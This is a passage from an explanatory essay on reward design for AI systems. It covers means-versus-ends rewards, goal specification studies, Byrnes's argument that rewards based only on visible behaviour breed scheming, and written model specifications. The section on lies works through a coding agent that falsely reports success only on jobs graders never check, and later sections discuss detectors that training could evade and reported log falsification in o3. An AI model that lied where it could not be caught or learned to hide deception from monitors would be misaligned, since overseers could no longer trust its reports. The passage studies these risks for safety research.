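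Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this result for this environment, in which the faulty reward is a mixture of the true reward and the value of each state, meaning the future reward a person expects from that state. However small the share of value in the mixture, the policy that maximises the mixture stays at the intermediate step forever if M is large enough and ε is small enough. They expect a similar problem wherever the final reward is rare and a step towards it is easy to repeat but worth little in itself.

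A careful designer can avoid the problem in this example with the potential-based bonuses described earlier. The robot would gain points when it picks up rubbish and lose them when it lets go, so holding on to the rubbish would earn nothing extra.

Rewarding a means as if it were an end is harder to avoid when the reward is learned from people's choices. Most people shown a robot holding a bag of rubbish and another with empty hands would probably choose the first, because they expect it to take the bag to the bin. The usual method for learning a reward from such choices treats them as evidence that holding rubbish is good in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps by the future reward they expect, this method, given unlimited data, learns each state's value plus a constant instead of its reward. When people compare longer clips, the method learns a mixture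 of value and reward.

Something like this has happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder, who often start treatment by resisting a compulsion for about a minute. If the therapist's reward treats each short success as an end in itself, its best policy may be to repeat that exercise forever, since a cured patient provides no more reward. A well-meaning company would notice and fix this, but it might then have to keep fixing similar problems one by one.

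### Asking for goals instead

Perhaps designers should describe the result they want instead of assigning points. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested whether people without AI expertise find this easier. Fifteen people watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, blocks being stacked and a self-driving car picking up a passenger. They had to specify the behaviour in each video twice, once by choosing the facts that should be true at the end and once by filling in a table of points for actions.

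Only 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the reward tables. The most common mistake in the goals was to include a fact that was true only along the way, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot puts the suitcase down at the end. People had again confused a means with an end. This mistake makes a goal impossible to achieve, but a reward table that gives points for holding the suitcase can still make the behaviour in the video the best one.

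The advantage of rewards disappeared in two follow-up studies. When the videos highlighted facts that stopped being true, five new participants got 73% of goals and 67% of rewards right. When fifteen others gave points for facts instead of actions, they got 67% of both right. A separate group of fifteen predicted behaviour correctly 93% of the time from a goal and 91% of the time from a reward table.

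Participants still strongly preferred goals. Writing a reward table took them about 80% longer and felt like more work. The study shows that untrained people can write rewards for small tasks about as well as they can write goals, but Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary, partly because the tasks were simple. The study also didn't test the situation in which rewarding a means does the most damage, because its agents couldn't get stuck in loops. A robot given points for holding a suitcase, for example, couldn't hold it forever.

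### Choosing a reward for what it builds

On the second view, a reward doesn't have to describe success. It only has to produce a learner that succeeds. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), turned this idea into a definition. Let F be the designer's own measure of success, which they call fitness by analogy with evolution. Then:

best reward = the reward r that gives the highest average F when the agent learns from r

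The average covers all the environments where the designer wants the agent to do well. The agent learns from r and doesn't need access to F. Because the definition includes a particular learner, changing the learner can change the best reward.

Suppose a robot holding a wrapper stands at the closed end of a corridor, ten squares from the bin. The designer cares only about binning the wrapper quickly, and the robot can plan just three moves ahead. If only binning the wrapper earns reward, every plan looks equally good until the bin is within three squares, so the robot wanders at random until then and takes 52 moves on average. If it also earns 0.1 points for each square it hasn't visited before, it walks straight to the bin in 10 moves. A robot that can plan the whole route would walk straight there without the bonus.

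In nature, exploration may work like this bonus. Singh and colleagues describe experiments in which, under certain conditions, hungry rats preferred exploring unfamiliar places to eating. Exploring helps animals survive, and evolution seems to have made it rewarding in itself. In the researchers' simulations, the best rewards motivated agents both to reach specific outcomes and to do activities for their own sake. They conclude that there is no sharp line between these two kinds of motivation, which differ only in how directly they are connected with fitness.

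This advice and the advice against rewarding a means suit different learners, because a bonus that makes up for one learner's weakness can mislead a stronger learner. The bonus for new squares helps the short-sighted robot in an empty corridor. In a building with a side room of twenty squares, the same bonus would give a robot that plans ahead 2 points for touring the room before going to the bin.

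Designers run into this problem without intending to. In a survey of 24 reinforcement learning experts, Knox and his colleagues found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error, training an agent, looking at its behaviour and changing the reward. This fits the reward to one algorithm and its settings. In their experiments, the best reward in one learning context could be inferior in another. Knox recommends first writing a reward for the outcome alone, then adding any hints as a separate function. The designer can then measure success by the first function and revise the hints when the learner improves.

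### Punishing lies and punishing detected lies

A designer who chooses a reward for the traits it will build into a system also has to predict what those traits will be. Steven Byrnes thinks the usual kind of reward will eventually make capable systems deceptive. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he points out that developers can punish only the lies they detect, so a penalty for lying is indistinguishable, for the learner, from a penalty for getting caught.

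Suppose a coding agent reports on jobs that have failed. It earns 0 for admitting failure, 1 for falsely claiming success without being caught, and −10 for a false claim that is caught. The graders catch 95% of false claims, so an agent that always lies averages −9.45, much less than an honest one. But suppose the 5% they miss are all about jobs with long log files that nobody reads. An agent that lies only about those jobs averages 0.05 per failed job, which is more than the honest agent earns. Increasing the penalty to 1,000 makes no difference to this agent, because its false claims are never caught.

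The agent has to be able to tell which lies are safe. Byrnes expects capable systems to learn such exceptions, since game-playing programs already learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost is blue. He thinks a preference for simple rules would favour honesty only if undetected lies brought no extra reward.

Byrnes also doubts that honeypots would solve the problem. A honeypot is a fake opportunity to misbehave, set up so that developers can punish a system that takes it. He compares a system punished this way to a prisoner who has been caught several times trying to escape. If a riot later leaves the gates open and the guards dead, the prisoner will leave, because the punishments taught him which escapes fail but he still wants to be free.

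Comparing a model to a prisoner assumes what the comparison is meant to show, at least for a model early in training. The prisoner wanted freedom before anyone locked him up, whereas a model gets some of its motives from the same training that punishes it, so early punishment might stop an unwanted motive from forming. The comparison works better for a model that already wants something its developers don't.

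Byrnes is mainly concerned with future systems that learn and plan more like people do. He would extend the argument to language models only if most of their competence came to depend on reinforcement learning instead of pretraining. He accepts that learning algorithms often miss strategies that would earn more reward. He thinks the restrained updates used in today's training on human preferences limit the damage, but notes that models trained with automatic checks have often lied and cheated.

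Evidence from current models can't easily settle the matter, because an honest model and a model that successfully hides its lies look alike to a grader. OpenAI had this difficulty with log falsification in o3.

### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes proposes an alternative reward that depends partly on what the agent is thinking. He calls ordinary rewards "behaviorist" because they depend only on visible actions and their results.

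Byrnes (2025), in *Reward Function Design*, uses human compassion as a model for an alternative to rewarding an AI system only for what graders can observe. He imagines a supernatural being offering him a button that would destroy a planet of happy aliens he could never observe and get his spouse a bubble tea. Nobody would ever know. He wouldn't press it, because just thinking about the aliens' suffering would feel bad. An AI system rewarded only for what graders can observe would have no equivalent feeling.

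Byrnes suggests that the brain manages this with a detector that learns to recognise other people from faces, voices and touch. The detector also responds when we think about somebody, but it updates only when people are present, so we don't unlearn our concern for friends whenever they leave the room. An AI version might read a network's internal activity and reduce the reward when the network considers deceiving someone. He presents this as a research direction and doesn't claim to have a working design.

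A reader asked Byrnes a fair question in *Doesn't the same argument you make for behaviorist RL failing apply to any non-perfect non-behaviorist RL?*. If a detector of deceptive thoughts misses some, training could favour those, just as it could favour undetected lies. Byrnes agreed that this applies to at least some rewards of the kind he proposes.

It is also the main objection to training on a model's written reasoning or internal activity. Suppose 10 of every 100 plans a model considers are deceptive, and a detector catches eight of them. If training eliminates those eight, deception falls from 10% to about 2% of the remaining plans. But the detector now finds nothing, so the developers can't see the deception that remains. If the hidden plans earn more reward than honest ones, further training will make them more common.

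Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, accepts this objection for language models and thinks that straightforward training of this kind is almost certainly a very bad idea. He expects it to be less of a problem in a system that, like the brain, keeps beliefs separate from desires. The reward would change the system's desires, while the detector would read its beliefs, which change in response to prediction errors. The reward would therefore put no direct pressure on the beliefs to become harder to read.

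A week later he added that this was too simple. If the system came up with a deceptive plan that the detector missed, the reward would still make the system repeat it. Separating beliefs from desires keeps training from directly creating such a plan, but training can still strengthen one that the system comes up with. One commenter suggested using these rewards to update only the weights responsible for desires, but admitted that a language model may not have such weights.

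Researchers disagree about whether to study methods that use a model's internals in training. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends the research and describes the opposing worry that AI companies will adopt the methods to make models more capable, and thereby ruin the tools that could reveal scheming. Until a detector is very hard to fool, it seems wiser to use it for testing and keep it out of the reward.

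### Written specifications

If a model's earlier learning determines much of its behaviour, designers should try to shape that learning. One tool for this is a model specification, a document that describes how a language model should behave. OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024, and Anthropic released a new version of its constitution for Claude in January 2026. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to provide such a document.

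Publishing a specification doesn't change a model's weights. Developers can bring one into training in several ways:

- People or models write example conversations that follow it, and the developers finetune the model on them.
- The model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to the document, then trains on the improved versions.
- A grader uses it as a marking scheme for reinforcement learning.
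- The model learns to predict the text of the specification, or other documents that describe a model behaving as it should.

Ordinary language has some advantages over a table of points. With it, a designer can explain that the robot should pick up rubbish in order to bin it, so holding rubbish has no value of its own. The designer can also include instructions such as "be consistent", which a reward based only on the current state may not be able to express.

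Some of what the document specifies can be lost when a grader uses it to score answers for training. A grader that sees one answer at a time can't check whether two answers are consistent. If the document requires both honesty and helpfulness without ranking them, the grader's scores will determine the trade-off. The grader can also miss lies, so Byrnes's argument applies to a reward based on a specification as much as to any other reward.

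The document experiments described earlier suggest that text can influence a model before it receives any reward, but only within limits. Jose and Stastny's model described reward hacking favourably and still became broadly misaligned when it learned to cheat. A model's ability to explain or endorse a specification is therefore weak evidence that the model will follow it.

The promise experiment with o3 is a harsher test because the developers' wishes conflicted with the grader's criteria, and the late checkpoint mostly followed the grader's criteria. That checkpoint hadn't received safety training, so the result doesn't measure how well released models follow OpenAI's specification. But it suggests that telling a model what its developers want may not be enough if the model has learned from its rewards to follow something else.

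### The recommendations compared

| Recommendation | What the designer controls | Best evidence for it | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a better objective | Which outcomes earn reward | Simple checks found that seven of nine driving rewards scored a crash above staying parked | A small reward for a means can make repeating it the best policy |
| Choose a reward for what it builds | Rewards and hints suited to a particular learner | In simulations by Singh and colleagues, the best rewards included indirect ones | A reward that suits one learner can mislead another |
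| Vary the training environment | The situations the agent meets | Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation | Designers may not think of the situation that matters |
| Reward thoughts as well as actions | A detector that reads the model's reasoning or internal activity | An analogy with human compassion | Training can favour bad thoughts that the detector misses |
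| Shape earlier learning | Documents, examples and a written specification | Documents changed how often a model cheated before it received any reward | Later rewards can outweigh what the model has read |

Designers can combine most of these methods, but some combinations make it harder to tell what worked. A specification used as the grader's marking scheme can't also serve as an independent test, since a model that has learned to produce what the grader rewards will score well on both. Inoculation prompting has a similar problem, because a model may behave well in ordinary tests but badly when a prompt resembles its training. Designers therefore need some tests that played no part in training, including tests for reward-seeking in which the grader would reward a different behaviour from the one the designers want.
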